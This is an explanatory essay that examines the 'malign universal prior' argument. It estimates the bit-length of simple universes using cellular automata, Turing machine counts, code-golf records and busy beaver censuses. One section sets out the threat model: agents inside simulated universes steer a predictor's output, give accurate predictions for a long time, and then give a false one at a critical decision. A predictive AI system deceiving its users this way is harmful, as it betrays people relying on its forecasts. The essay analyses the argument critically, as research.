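# Why short programs would contain evolved goal-directed agents

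## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in 1964, is a probability distribution over the outputs of all computer programs. Shorter programs get more weight, and each extra bit of length halves it. The prior is an idealised starting point for someone predicting a sequence of bits from an unknown source, who then updates it as the bits arrive. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that some very short programs compute whole worlds, that life evolves in such worlds, and that the resulting agents account for a significant share of the prior's weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at greater length. The argument's premise draws on computability theory, cosmology and biology.

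### The universal prior

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other one, provided it receives a description of the machine to imitate. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, define the prior by filling the input tape of a universal machine U with fair coin flips and asking how likely U is to output a given string x. A particular program of 20 bits appears on the tape only if 20 flips in a row land the right way, which happens with probability 2⁻²⁰. A program one bit longer needs one more lucky flip, so its chance is half as large. Many different programs can produce the same x, and their chances add:

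m(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p with U(p) = x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. MathWorld describes m(x) as the chance that a stream of random bits begins with a program that makes U output x. For "begins with" to make sense, no valid program may be the opening stretch of another one; the machine then knows where its program ends, and the weights cannot add up to more than 1. They add up to somewhat less, because some inputs set the machine running forever. Nobody can compute m exactly, since no general method decides which programs will halt, but it is possible to approximate it from below.

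If coin flips produced a string of one hundred 1s directly, its probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, the same as for any other string of that length. Its probability under the universal prior is much higher, because a short program can print "1" a hundred times. The length of the shortest program that prints a string x is called the description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of x and is written K(x). A theorem Leonid Levin published in 1974 shows that m(x), the probability of x under the universal prior, equals 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor, so the shortest program always contributes a sizeable part of m(x).

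Suppose, for example, that only two programs reproduce the bits seen so far. Program A is 20 bits long and predicts that the next bit will be 0, while program B is 30 bits long and predicts a 1. A has weight 2⁻²⁰, roughly one in a million, and B has weight 2⁻³⁰, roughly one in a billion. A therefore has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of B, so the prior puts about 99.9% on the 0. If the next bit is a 1 instead, A is ruled out and B gets all the weight. Longer programs can also match a shorter one if there are enough of them. If 1,024 different 30-bit programs had all predicted a 1, their combined weight would have equaled A's.

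A program that computes a world may never halt, and the sum above leaves such programs out. Hutter and colleagues therefore give a second version for growing sequences, M(x), which counts programs whose output starts with x, whether or not they halt. This is the relevant version for universes. If some computable process μ generates the sequence, the total expected squared error of the prior's predictions over the whole infinite sequence is at most K(μ)·(ln 2)/2, or about 347 for a process with a 1,000-bit description.

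All these lengths depend on the choice of U. As MathWorld notes, a different universal machine changes m by at most a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If a translator from one machine's language to the other's takes 100 bits, a string's weight can differ between the two machines by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Xu points out that a universe can have a large weight in one version of the prior and a small one in another.

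### Cellular automata and computational universality

The standard example of a simple world in this debate is a cellular automaton: a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, all updated at once by one local rule. The best known is Conway's Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Its grid is an infinite plane of squares, each live or dead, and each square has eight neighbours. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy--Complexity Plane* (2026) gives the whole rule in three lines:

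- a live cell stays live if it has 2 or 3 live neighbours;
- a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly 3 live neighbours;
- in every other case the cell is dead at the next step.

Three live cells in a horizontal row show how this works. The middle one has two live neighbours and survives, the two ends have one each and die, and the squares directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive. The row is now vertical, and one step later it is horizontal again. Other small patterns travel, such as the glider, which has five live cells and reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and their collisions can act as logic gates.

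With enough such parts one can build a computer. Computational universality is a system's ability to carry out any computation, given a suitable starting state, and *Spatiotemporal Dynamics* credits Paul Rendell with a 2011 proof that Life has it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) explains what such a proof involves. An encoder turns the input into a starting pattern, the automaton runs, and a decoder reads the result off the grid. The encoder and decoder have to be computationally simpler than the calculation in question, because otherwise they could do it themselves and the automaton might contribute nothing. According to *Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (2025), some early definitions were so loose that "shift" automata, which only slide their contents along, counted as universal.

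Laws simpler than Life's also pass the stricter test. Rule 110 is a one-dimensional automaton with two states, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Cotler and colleagues proved that it can imitate a universal Turing machine with an encoder and decoder whose running time grows only polynomially. They call this local universality, meaning that a computer fits into a finite patch of the grid and expands as it needs more memory. Life is both locally and globally universal. Global universality is stronger, and means that an automaton can reproduce the whole infinite history of any other automaton of the same or lower dimension, region by region.

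Universality gives Christiano's premise some support, but only to a limited extent. It implies that any program a computer can run, including a detailed simulation of a living planet, can also run in Life from some starting state. It doesn't establish how many bits it takes to write that state down, or whether anything like it would form without a designer.

### How a program can amount to a universe

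A universe program consists of a law, a starting state, and a rule for reading bits out of the resulting history. The lengths of the parts add, so their weights multiply. If the law took 50 bits, the starting state 30, and the read-out rule 20 (invented figures), the program would be 100 bits long and have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

A program that simulates a world also needs a read-out rule to turn the world's states into output, because the universal prior is a distribution over outputs and a program that prints nothing makes no predictions. In Christiano's example, the rule samples one cell of an automaton at a fixed frequency. Xu adds other examples, such as whether a certain pattern is present in a region, or whether the number of live cells is odd or even. Since the output may depend on only a small part of the world, a program can contain agents who never affect it.

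### What Christiano and Xu claim

Christiano wrote that "specifying a consequentialist probably requires very very few bits." He imagined a huge universe with simple laws, like our own, running for a very long time. He thought it quite likely that life with goals would appear somewhere in it and, if the universe were hospitable, would gradually spread until it controlled most of that universe. He expected Turing machines with as few as two to four internal states to be capable of producing "rich physical universes that are hospitable to life," but he gave no construction.

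Xu makes a similar argument. He says a lawful universe takes "very few bits" to specify, citing the Game of Life as an example, and that it is "quite likely that agents with preferences (consequentialists) will appear somewhere" in such a universe. His main reason is that evolution is "a relatively simple mathematical regularity" and so should occur in many universes. He estimates that specifying a suitable universe takes 10 to 1,000 bytes.

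Christiano and Xu use "consequentialist" for any agent that picks actions for their effects on what it wants, however selfish or strange those wants may be. In ethics, the word means someone who judges actions right or wrong by their outcomes. A foraging animal might meet Christiano and Xu's definition, but the agents in their argument must be far more capable. They must work out the basic laws of their own universe and reason about programs that compute it. Evidence that simple animals evolve easily would support the premise as worded but fall well short of showing that agents this capable evolve.

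The bar is higher because of what Christiano and Xu fear such agents would do once they existed. Agents who found that their physics was simple could infer that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior, and could guess which parts of their world a short read-out rule would sample. By controlling those parts, they could output accurate predictions of some other world for a long time, then a false one when someone there relied on the prior for an important decision. In Xu's example, humans are the agents. A program simulates our universe and prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, so people could alter its output by moving iron. There is much dispute over whether the scheme could work. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion takes place, lists posts from 2018 to 2025. The sceptical post *Am I confused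 about the malign universal prior argument* opens with its author admitting that the argument never made sense to them. Cole Wyeth (2025) writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that he used to think a prior that reasons properly about being in a simulation is simply correct, and that its user should agree with it. He has since moved "somewhat" towards Christiano.

### The links in the premise

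That they exist at all, in programs short enough to matter, depends on a chain of claims:

1. The law is cheap: a short program can state the rules of a world rich enough for living things.
2. Enough short programs have such laws, and the rest, which may halt at once, repeat themselves or print noise, do not swamp them.
3. The constants suit life. Where a law contains adjustable numbers, as known physics does, workable values must not take too many bits to write down.
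4. The starting state suits life as well, and is itself cheap to describe.
5. Replicators are possible, meaning that under this law some pattern produces copies of itself which can do the same.
6. Replicators arise from a start that nobody arranged for the purpose.
7. Evolution leads from the first replicators to agents with goals, and eventually to civilizations able to study their own physics.
8. Running time costs nothing, however many steps all this takes.
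9. The mass adds up: the programs that satisfy every condition above have a combined weight large enough to care about.

Link 8 is true by definition for the universal prior, because ℓ(p) measures a program's length in bits, regardless of how many steps it runs. The other links are open to doubt to different degrees, but a weak link may only reduce the total weight of the programs that qualify, without defeating the argument. If one in a thousand otherwise suitable programs (by weight) gets past link 6, the total falls by a factor of a thousand, which is the same as making every program about 10 bits longer. Christiano also converts probabilities into bits this way.

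Life can be rare within a single world without undermining the claim, which is only that life appears somewhere. A short program can specify an enormous space and number of steps. If replicators start on one planet in 10⁴⁰ and the world has 10⁵⁰ planets, they start on about 10¹⁰ planets. But a larger space doesn't help if the world's law makes replicators impossible or the starting state settles into a frozen pattern everywhere.

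### Three readings of the claim

"Short programs contain evolved agents" can mean at least three things, and arguments for one often pass as arguments for another.

On the existence reading, at least one short program contains such agents. Xu leans on this reading when he calls the worry "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", since one simple universe with the right inhabitants would be enough. But existence alone guarantees very little weight. A proven example 200 bits long would guarantee a weight of only 2⁻²⁰⁰, about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and showing that the weight is higher would require a further argument.

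The typicality reading is that most short programs with rich behaviour contain agents. Settling this takes a survey of many laws and starting states, or a general reason why life tends to accompany complexity, rather than a single example. Xu's remark about evolution is one such general reason. The Game of Life and Rule 110 are less useful here because people picked them out for their unusual behaviour.

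On the mass reading, programs with agents hold much of the prior's weight. This does not follow from typicality, because rich programs might be so rare among short ones that all of them together weigh little. The mass reading could also be true without typicality, because a single very short program that produces a universe with life could outweigh many longer programs that produce barren ones. In the earlier example, one 20-bit program weighed as much as 1,024 programs of 30 bits.

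"Much of the weight" also needs a standard of comparison, and the authors use only part of the prior. Christiano estimates the agents' share after setting aside the cases in which the prior does nothing interesting. Xu asks that a universe be simple relative to the other programs that predict equally well. The agents' share might be negligible among all programs but large among those that print anything structured, and it could change again among the few that match a given body of data.

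## How many bits a simple universe costs

The law is the part of a universe program whose length is easiest to calculate. A cellular automaton's law is a finite table with one entry for each situation a cell can be in, giving the cell's next state. Specifying one law from a family of similar ones therefore takes a number of bits equal to the number of entries times the bits per entry. A complete program is longer, because it must also set up the grid, apply the law repeatedly, start from some pattern and print something.

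### The bits in a rule

Rule 110 is one of the elementary cellular automata. A cell and its two neighbours can form 2³ = 8 different arrangements, and a rule assigns each one a single bit, the cell's next state. A rule therefore takes 8 bits to specify, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 110 is named after its bits, which for the arrangements from 111 down to 000 are 01101110, or 110 in binary.

In Life, a cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. These nine cells can form 512 arrangements, so an arbitrary rule would take 512 bits to specify. Life's rule takes far fewer because it depends only on the cell's state and how many of its neighbours are live, not where they are. With two states and nine possible counts (0 to 8), a "Life-like" rule has 18 entries and takes 18 bits, so there are 262,144 such rules. Only three of Life's entries produce a live cell. LifeWiki's *Conway's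 Game of Life* gives the rule the number 6152, which is 8 + 2048 + 4096, one power of two for each of those entries. The Wolfram Language orders the same 18 entries differently, and in Wolfram's *Implement Conway's Game of Life* the rule is number 224, or 32 + 64 + 128. In binary, 6152 has 13 digits and 224 has only 8, so a scheme that gives small numbers short codes would assign the same rule different code lengths under the two numberings. The 18-bit figure assumes that all Life-like rules have equal weight.

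*Fully self-directed replication* (2019), a post on Adam Goucher's mathematics blog Complex Projective 4-Space, gives a general formula. If cells have n states and x distinct neighbourhoods can occur, there are nˣ possible rules, and choosing one takes x·log₂(n) bits. For Life, x is 18 and n is 2, which gives 18 bits.

Goucher uses the formula to compare Life with automata that people designed to hold self-copying machines. The automata of Christopher Langton, E. F. Codd, and Chou and Reggia each take 25,056 bits. They have eight states, and a cell's future depends on itself and the four cells that share an edge with it. Four neighbours with eight states each can form 4,096 arrangements, or 1,044 if rotated copies count as one. Each arrangement can occur with any of the cell's own eight states, so the rule table has 8,352 entries of 3 bits each. John von Neumann's original automaton had 29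 states and lacked this rotational symmetry. The table for Renato Nobili's 32-state adaptation has 32⁵ entries of 5 bits each, or 167,772,160 bits (about 21 megabytes).

These figures are upper bounds, since a rule with a pattern can have a much shorter description than its table. The rule "add up the five cells and keep the remainder after dividing by 8" belongs to the same family as Codd's and has the same 25,056-bit table, yet it fits in a sentence. Fewer than one in a thousand rules in the family can have a description that saves more than ten bits, because there aren't enough shorter bit strings. But Codd and von Neumann designed their rules for a purpose, so those rules probably compress better than most.

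A short law can also simulate a longer one. Goucher describes a large Life pattern that behaves like a single cell of any eight-state automaton with four neighbours. The pattern contains the other automaton's rule as a table of 4,096 entries, which at 3 bits each is 12,288 bits. Life's law takes only 18 bits to specify, but the starting state has to include the table.

### Small Turing machines

The same kind of count works for Turing machines. A machine with n internal states and two tape symbols has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction specifies a symbol to write (2 options), a direction to move (2 options), and either a next state or a halt (n + 1 options), so there are (4(n+1))^(2n) machines.

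| States | Possible machines | Bits to pick one | Bits if instructions can also print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,736 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 24.0 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 25,600,000,000 | 34.6 | 47.3 |

Christiano's guess that two to four states are enough for a world with life thus amounts to a guess of about 14 to 35 bits. The last column allows for output by letting each instruction also print a 0, a 1 or nothing, which triples the options. Christiano didn't fix the number of tape symbols either, and using three instead of two would raise the range, without printing, to between 25 and 59 bits. Duplicates lower these figures slightly, because renaming the states or swapping left and right gives a different table for the same machine. A four-state machine typically has 12 equivalent tables, which reduces its figure by 3.6 bits.

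The count also assumes that the tape starts blank. Stephen Wolfram questions that convention in *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007). His impression is that people in the 1950s simply assumed every cell would start as 0. He sees no natural reason to prefer this to all 1s or a repeating block such as 01, though he rules out a starting tape that would itself take a universal computer to prepare. A repeating block adds only the bits needed to specify the block and an instruction to repeat it, while an arbitrary pattern adds about one bit per cell.

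### From a rule to a whole program

Eighteen bits are enough to pick out Life only for a program that already has a grid, knows which cells are neighbours and updates them all together. The universal prior charges for those parts too. Code golf, a pastime in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task, provides some real measurements. The competition site code.golf lists these records for Life, among others:

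| Language | Bytes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| K | 38 | 304 |
| GolfScript | 44 | 352 |
| Assembly | 62 | 496 |
| Python | 103 | 824 |
| C | 104 | 832 |
| brainfuck | 205 | 1,640 |
| TeX | 371 | 2,968 |

These programs solve code.golf's *Game of Life* task, which is to take a 32×32 grid and print the next step, treating everything outside the grid as dead. A universe program would also need an endless plane, a loop and its own starting pattern, but it could do without the bytes that read and print the characters for live and dead cells.

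APL Wiki's *Conway's Game of Life* has a version by Arthur Whitney, also in K, which works directly on numbers and takes 24 characters, or 192 bits. It adds up each 3×3 block, including the middle cell. The middle cell is live at the next step if the total is 3, or if the total is 4 and the cell is already live. This matches Life's rule because a total of 3 means either a dead cell with three live neighbours or a live cell with two, and a total of 4 means that a live middle cell has three live neighbours.

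An endless run takes more bits. The programmer xem, in *Golfing the Game of Life (and its variations)* (2016), reports a 126-byte JavaScript version of the bare algorithm and a 221-byte running version with a 100×100 grid, a display and a pseudo-random starting state. The extra 95 bytes are 760 bits, about forty times as many as it takes to choose Life's rule from its family. Some of those bits are for drawing on a web page, so the figure overstates what a universe program would need.

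Golf records are upper limits on the length of the shortest program, and some are probably loose. In brainfuck, the best program on code.golf is 205 bytes and the next best is 1,190. The creator of the language iogii wrote a 26-byte solution in it, listed in code.golf's *Game of Life in iogii in Chars*. Byte counts can also exaggerate the information in a program. Brainfuck has only eight commands, so each needs only 3 bits, and the 205-byte program holds at most 615 bits.

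K and APL are short partly because they have powerful operations for grids of numbers built in. Binary lambda calculus, which John Tromp invented in 2004 to make description length concrete, has almost nothing built in. Its programs consist entirely of functions. The bits 00 begin a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of 1s ending in a 0 names a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010, four bits long. *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives several longer examples:

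- a program that prints 65,536 ones takes 55 bits;
- a program that marks which numbers are prime, without end, takes 167 bits;
- a universal machine for the language takes 232 bits.

The prime program grows to 176 bits if it has to mark its own end, as programs must under the universal prior.

The same source gives a rough upper bound for Life. It includes an 829-bit brainfuck interpreter, written for a version of the language that reads whole bytes. Adding the 205-byte Life program and the bracket that must follow it gives 2,477 bits, provided the program and the interpreter use compatible dialects of brainfuck. A direct translation would surely be much shorter. If the examples above are any guide, a few hundred bits seems plausible for the law and the update loop together.

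### Xu's tally

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu's central estimate for a universe with goal-directed agents is well below that. He uses Life as the model and adds up three bit counts.

For the rule, Xu cites Life programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, without naming the languages, and takes the smallest. He counts it as only about 4 bytes of information, or 32 bits, which is the judgement of a friend who plays code golf and not a measurement. Picking out the rule takes 18 of those bits, leaving only 14 for the grid, the counting of neighbours and the updating, so the language must supply nearly all of that machinery. The shortest K program on code.golf is 272 bits longer than Xu's figure, a difference that changes the probability by a factor of about 10⁸² under the universal prior.

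Xu allows 8 bytes for the starting pattern, one bit for each cell of an 8×8 square. This is a guess, and he says he is no expert. For comparison, he cites the smallest Life pattern that grows forever, which has 10 cells, and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in HighLife, a variant in which a dead cell also comes alive with six live neighbours. Neither is evidence about intelligent life, because a pattern can grow forever by leaving a trail of debris, and HighLife follows different rules. The replicators people have built in Life are vastly larger.

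An 8×8 square can hold 2⁶⁴ patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and Xu requires at least one of them to lead to intelligent life, though nobody has shown that any does. If the smallest suitable pattern filled a 32×32 square and had no shorter description, specifying the start would take 1,024 bits instead of 64. A 1,000×1,000 square would take a million. The 64-bit guess could also be too high. Xem's program fills its grid from a short pseudo-random formula, and the same method could fill a far larger area with hardly any extra bits, but nobody has shown that life would follow from that kind of start either.

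The estimate of 2 bytes (16 bits) for reading out is also a guess. Xu assumes that naming the cell to sample takes almost no bits, and he lets the interval between samples be whichever large number is easiest to specify. He mentions busy beaver numbers, which are the longest running times of halting machines of a given size. Tiny programs can define enormous numbers, but 16 bits is tight. In binary lambda calculus, the program that prints 65,536 ones uses 55 bits.

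The three figures add up to 14 bytes. Xu says "maybe 16 bytes", or 128 bits, and then widens this to between 10 and 1,000 bytes, which corresponds to weights from about 10⁻²⁴ down to about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸. That range easily covers the uncertainty about the rule. Replacing the 4-byte figure with code.golf's K program would bring the total to 48 bytes, and using the TeX program would bring it to 381. The range may not cover the uncertainty about the starting state, because no measurement limits how large that state might have to be. A square of 90×90 cells, written out cell by cell, would already exceed 1,000 bytes.

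### The choice of universal machine

All these figures depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing machines shifts a figure by at most the length of an interpreter, but interpreters are long compared with these programs. The brainfuck interpreter is 829 bits long, more than six times Xu's whole estimate. A virtual machine for binary lambda calculus by the programmer Justine (2022) takes 521 bytes of ordinary processor code, or 4,168 bits. Both lengths are upper limits on what an interpreter needs, since shorter ones may exist.

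Saying that a universe takes "very few bits" means little without naming the machine. An extra 829 bits would hardly matter for a program of a billion bits, but the choice of machine can determine whether a 128-bit program counts as short. Any universal machine can be changed so that a program starting with 1 runs Life from a fixed pattern and prints one of its cells, while a program starting with 0 runs as before on the remaining bits. The new machine is still universal, and every old program is only one bit longer, but the Life universe now takes a single bit and holds half the total weight.

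Xu argues that this freedom helps the agents, because they could direct their efforts at users whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe a short program. He therefore uses the smallest Life program. He estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion universes have a suitable machine, which adds 20 to 30 bits, though he says he isn't sure. That addition looks low if simpler machines are more likely, because building in Life to shorten its program by 272 bits would make the machine's own description roughly 272 bits longer. But people don't choose languages that way, and the Wolfram Language, for example, has a built-in function for cellular automata because its designers wanted one.

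The choice of machine also affects which worlds have short programs. In the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano calls Life "an extremely unnatural physics" for a prior based on Turing machines. Such a machine changes one tape cell at a time. To run Life, it has to store a two-dimensional plane on a one-dimensional tape and move back and forth to count neighbours, which takes extra instructions. The worlds with the shortest Turing machine programs would probably look nothing like Life, so the golf records can't be used to estimate the length of those programs.

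## What share of short programs does anything complex

A few hundred bits may be enough to encode a Life-like law and the loop that runs it, but most programs of that length do something else, and the universal prior gives them weight too. The second link in the premise therefore depends on how often short programs produce anything rich enough for life. Mathematicians and hobbyists have surveyed small automata and Turing machines several times, in some cases exhaustively. The surveys don't all count the same thing, because a program can be complex in one sense and trivial in another.

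### Four senses of complexity

Some programs produce output that looks random. Rule 30 is an elementary automaton like Rule 110, and when it starts from a single live cell, the successive states of that cell look like coin flips. Wolfram's software Mathematica used them to generate random numbers. The sequence still has a short description, because specifying the rule takes only 8 bits and the program that runs it is small. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is computationally universal.

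Other programs have a long transient, the stretch of activity before a system halts or starts to repeat. A machine that counts upwards in binary never repeats, so its transient is endless. But its output doesn't look random, and anyone can write down the millionth number, 11110100001001000000, without running the machine.

Computational universality describes what a system could do from the right starting state, which may differ greatly from what it usually does. Under Rule 110, which is universal, a line of dead cells stays dead forever. Matthew Cook's proof of Rule 110's universality, published in 2004, uses a simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system, which holds a string of bits and a fixed list of words. At each step it deletes the first bit and moves to the next word on the list, and if the deleted bit was a 1, it adds that word to the end of the string. Cotler and colleagues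 trace the conversion from an ordinary Turing machine to a "clockwise" one, then to a cyclic tag system, and then to a pattern of gliders in Rule 110. The pattern needs repeating blocks that stretch endlessly to the left and right.

The physicist Charles Bennett defined the fourth sense, logical depth, in 1988. An object is deep if every program that produces it without wasting bits takes a long time to run. For a string x and an allowance of s bits,

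D_s(x) = min T(p), over all programs p with U(p) = x and ℓ(p) − K(p) < s,

where T(p) is the running time of p. The condition on length excludes programs that simply contain the answer. A program that prints a million stored digits of π is fast, but it could be compressed enormously, so only programs that calculate the digits count.

Random strings are shallow by this definition, because the best way to produce one is to store it and print it. The standard example is the halting probability Ω, which is the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p that halt. No program can compress the first n bits of Ω by more than a constant, so those bits are about as shallow as coin flips. A table showing which programs of up to n bits halt is deep, although it doesn't look random. Anyone with the first n bits of Ω could work out the table, but the calculation would take longer than any computable function of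 n.

Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result called the slow-growth law. For a string x and two allowances s₂ > s₁, the chance that a coin-flip program turns x into something whose depth at s₂ exceeds the sum of x's depth at s₁ and the program's running time is at most about 2^−(s₂−s₁). A world that starts from a simple or random state must therefore run for a long time before it contains anything deep. Depth is the closest of the four senses to what Christiano and Xu need, since organisms and civilizations carry traces of a long history, but the halting table is also deep and contains no organisms.

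### What rarity costs in bits

A share of one in 1,000 also converts to about 10 bits when it is a share of rules. If one in 1,000 of the 262,144 Life-like rules is suitable for life, there are about 262 suitable rules. Specifying one rule takes 18 bits, but any of the 262 will do, and together they make up 262 × 2⁻¹⁸, or about 2⁻¹⁰, of all the rules. If the rest of the program takes 300 bits, the suitable programs together have about the same weight as one 310-bit program.

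If one in a million short programs does anything complex, specifying one of them takes about 20 bits, and if one in a billion does, it takes about 30. Both are small next to the 829 bits of the brainfuck interpreter.

### Censuses of cellular automata

In the 1980s Wolfram sorted automata into four classes according to how they usually look after a random start. The table shows a common sorting of the 256 elementary rules. In the last column, rules that differ only by swapping left with right or live with dead count as one, which leaves 88.

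| Class | Usual behaviour | Rules (of 256) | Distinct rules (of 88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All cells end up in the same state | 24 | 8 |
| 2 | Fixed or repeating local patterns | 192 | 65 |
| 3 | Random-looking | 26 | 11 |
| 4 | Local structures that move and collide | 14 | 4 |

Class 4 rules make up about 5% of the total, which corresponds to 4 bits. The sorting is done partly by eye, and authors disagree about borderline cases such as Rules 41 and 106. Among the elementary rules, only Rule 110 and its three equivalents have been proved universal, so selecting for universality takes at most 6 bits here. Rule 54 is the leading candidate among the others.

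A rule is too simple to be globally universal if two people who each know half of the starting line can always predict a later state by exchanging very few bits. *Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata* (2014) used arguments of this kind to show that most of the 88 rules are simple, and left 33 open. The 33 include Rules 30, 54 and 110, but also Rule 204, under which no cell ever changes, so the true number of candidates is smaller.

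For Life-like rules, David Eppstein's 2010 survey gives a quick way to set aside unpromising ones. Half of the 262,144 rules bring a dead cell to life when it has no live neighbours, so empty space doesn't stay empty. Of the 131,072 rules that remain:

- half bring a cell to life when it has one live neighbour, and every finite pattern explodes in all directions;
- a quarter need at least two live neighbours for a birth, and most patterns still explode;
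- an eighth need at least four, and no pattern can ever spread beyond the rectangle it starts in;
- the last eighth need at least three and allow a birth with exactly three.

The last group has 16,384 rules, including Life and HighLife. An eighth corresponds to 3 bits, but being in the group only means that a rule's patterns can move and grow without always exploding. The filter also depends on what counts as interesting. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used an AI vision model to search the Life-like rules for those whose images kept changing in new ways. The top four rules all belong to the half in which empty space comes alive.

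In *On Local Symmetries and Universality in Cellular Automata*, Boyer and Theyssier (2009) proved that in several families of rules, including the one that contains Life, the share of universal rules approaches 100% as the number of states or the size of the neighbourhood grows. Their result concerns global universality, the stronger kind.

The reason is easiest to see in "captive" automata, studied in earlier work, where a cell can only take on a state already present in its neighbourhood. Any ten states of a captive automaton form a smaller automaton, because cells in those states can never produce an eleventh. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million ten-state captive rules is universal. A randomly chosen captive rule with 50 million states contains five million separate groups of ten, and the chance that none of them is universal is less than 1%. But with three cells to a neighbourhood,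 that rule's table has more than 10²³ entries. The theorem shows that universality is not rare in large rule tables, but it doesn't show how common it is in tables of 18 or 100 bits.

### Every Turing machine with up to five states

The most complete census comes from the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962. It asks for the largest number of steps, S(n), that a two-symbol machine with n states can take on a blank tape before halting. Proving a value of S(n) requires settling whether each n-state machine halts. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that an online collaboration proved in 2024 that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof into Lean,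 another proof assistant, in July 2026.

There are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, five-state tables if all ways of halting count as one. The collaboration avoided most of them by starting with an empty table and filling in an instruction only when the machine first needed it. That left 181,385,789 machines:

| Outcome | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | 48,379,894 | 26.7% |
| Enters a loop | 126,994,099 | 70.0% |
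| Never halts, by a check on short blocks of tape | 6,005,142 | 3.3% |
| Never halts, by other general methods | 6,641 | 0.004% |
| Never halts, by an individual proof | 13 | 0.000007% |

A loop here means that the machine returns to an earlier arrangement, possibly shifted along the tape. Many of the other non-halting machines are "bouncers" or counters. Bouncers sweep back and forth over a steadily growing pattern. Blanchard and colleagues list counters in bases 2, 3 and 3/2, and in a base built from the Fibonacci numbers. Other machines draw fractals.

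The 13 individual cases show that machines with only five states can behave in complicated ways. Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps and then settles into a loop 8,468,569,863 steps long. Skelet #10 runs two Fibonacci counters and would halt if they ever lost synchronization, but they never do. Skelet #17 rearranges a list of numbers in a way related to Gray code, an ordering of binary numbers in which neighbours differ by one bit. Its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long. In the senses above, Skelet #1 has a very long transient, but none of the 13 is known to be universal or to contain anything like an organism.

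The percentages in the table exaggerate how common such machines are. A machine whose first instruction is "move right and stay in the same state" moves along the blank tape forever, regardless of its other nine instructions. The census counts all 21⁹ instruction tables that begin this way as one machine. Of the 21 possible first instructions, 5 make the machine halt at once or move in one direction forever, so almost a quarter of all instruction tables are trivial from the first step. Each of the 13 individual cases represents only 1,008 instruction tables, counting those that rename its states, mirror its moves or change the one instruction it never uses. Together, the 13 cases make up about one instruction table in 1.3 billion, or 30 bits rather than the 24 calculated from the census.

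The census also left out machines with no halting instruction. They can never halt, so the collaboration had no reason to study them, but a program that computes a universe doesn't need to halt. The published counts imply that about 786 million distinct machines of this kind eventually use all ten of their instructions. They represent about 0.2% of all five-state tables, and nobody has classified them. Blanchard and colleagues note that some of them enter loops far larger than that of Skelet #1.

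A proof that a machine never halts can also leave out what else the machine does. The block method, for instance, only has to show that the short blocks on the tape can never give rise to an arrangement that makes the machine halt. A machine with complex behavior could pass that test as easily as one with simple behavior.

### Christiano's two to four states

For machines with two symbols and a blank tape, the census offers little support for Christiano's guess that two to four states are enough for a world with life. It covers 858,909 four-state machines, and all but 20,843 halt or loop. The block method settles all but two of the rest. No known machine of this size produces anything resembling a world, though some produce counters and similar patterns. The machines without a halting instruction remain unclassified.

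Once machines have six states, whether some of them halt is an unsolved mathematical problem. One of them, Antihydra, repeatedly replaces a number x with 3x/2 if x is even and with (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and so on. The machine halts if the odd numbers become more than twice as common as the even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like coin flips, the chance that this will ever happen is about 10 to the power of minus 224 million, but nobody can prove that it won't. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a similar rule.

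By 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 1,303 unsettled six-state machines, or 608 if equivalent ones count once. That is about one in 25 million of the machines in the six-state census. A BusyBeaverWiki list gave the number as 1,458,704 in May 2023, and AI systems have helped settle many of the most recent cases. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes so many steps that writing the number down requires towers of exponents whose heights are themselves such towers. A six-state machine takes about 58 bits to specify, by the previous section's count, so a program that short can produce long transients and hard arithmetic.

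Christiano didn't limit his machines to two symbols, and extra symbols can replace states. Hydra, a close relative of Antihydra, has only two states but five symbols, and takes about 49 bits to specify. BusyBeaverWiki lists it as one of 37 machines of that size that remained unsettled on 3 November 2026. So a machine within Christiano's range of states can behave in ways that mathematicians can't predict. But the unpredictability comes from the sequence of odd and even values that a growing number takes, which is closer to Rule 30's randomness than to anything with parts that could reproduce.

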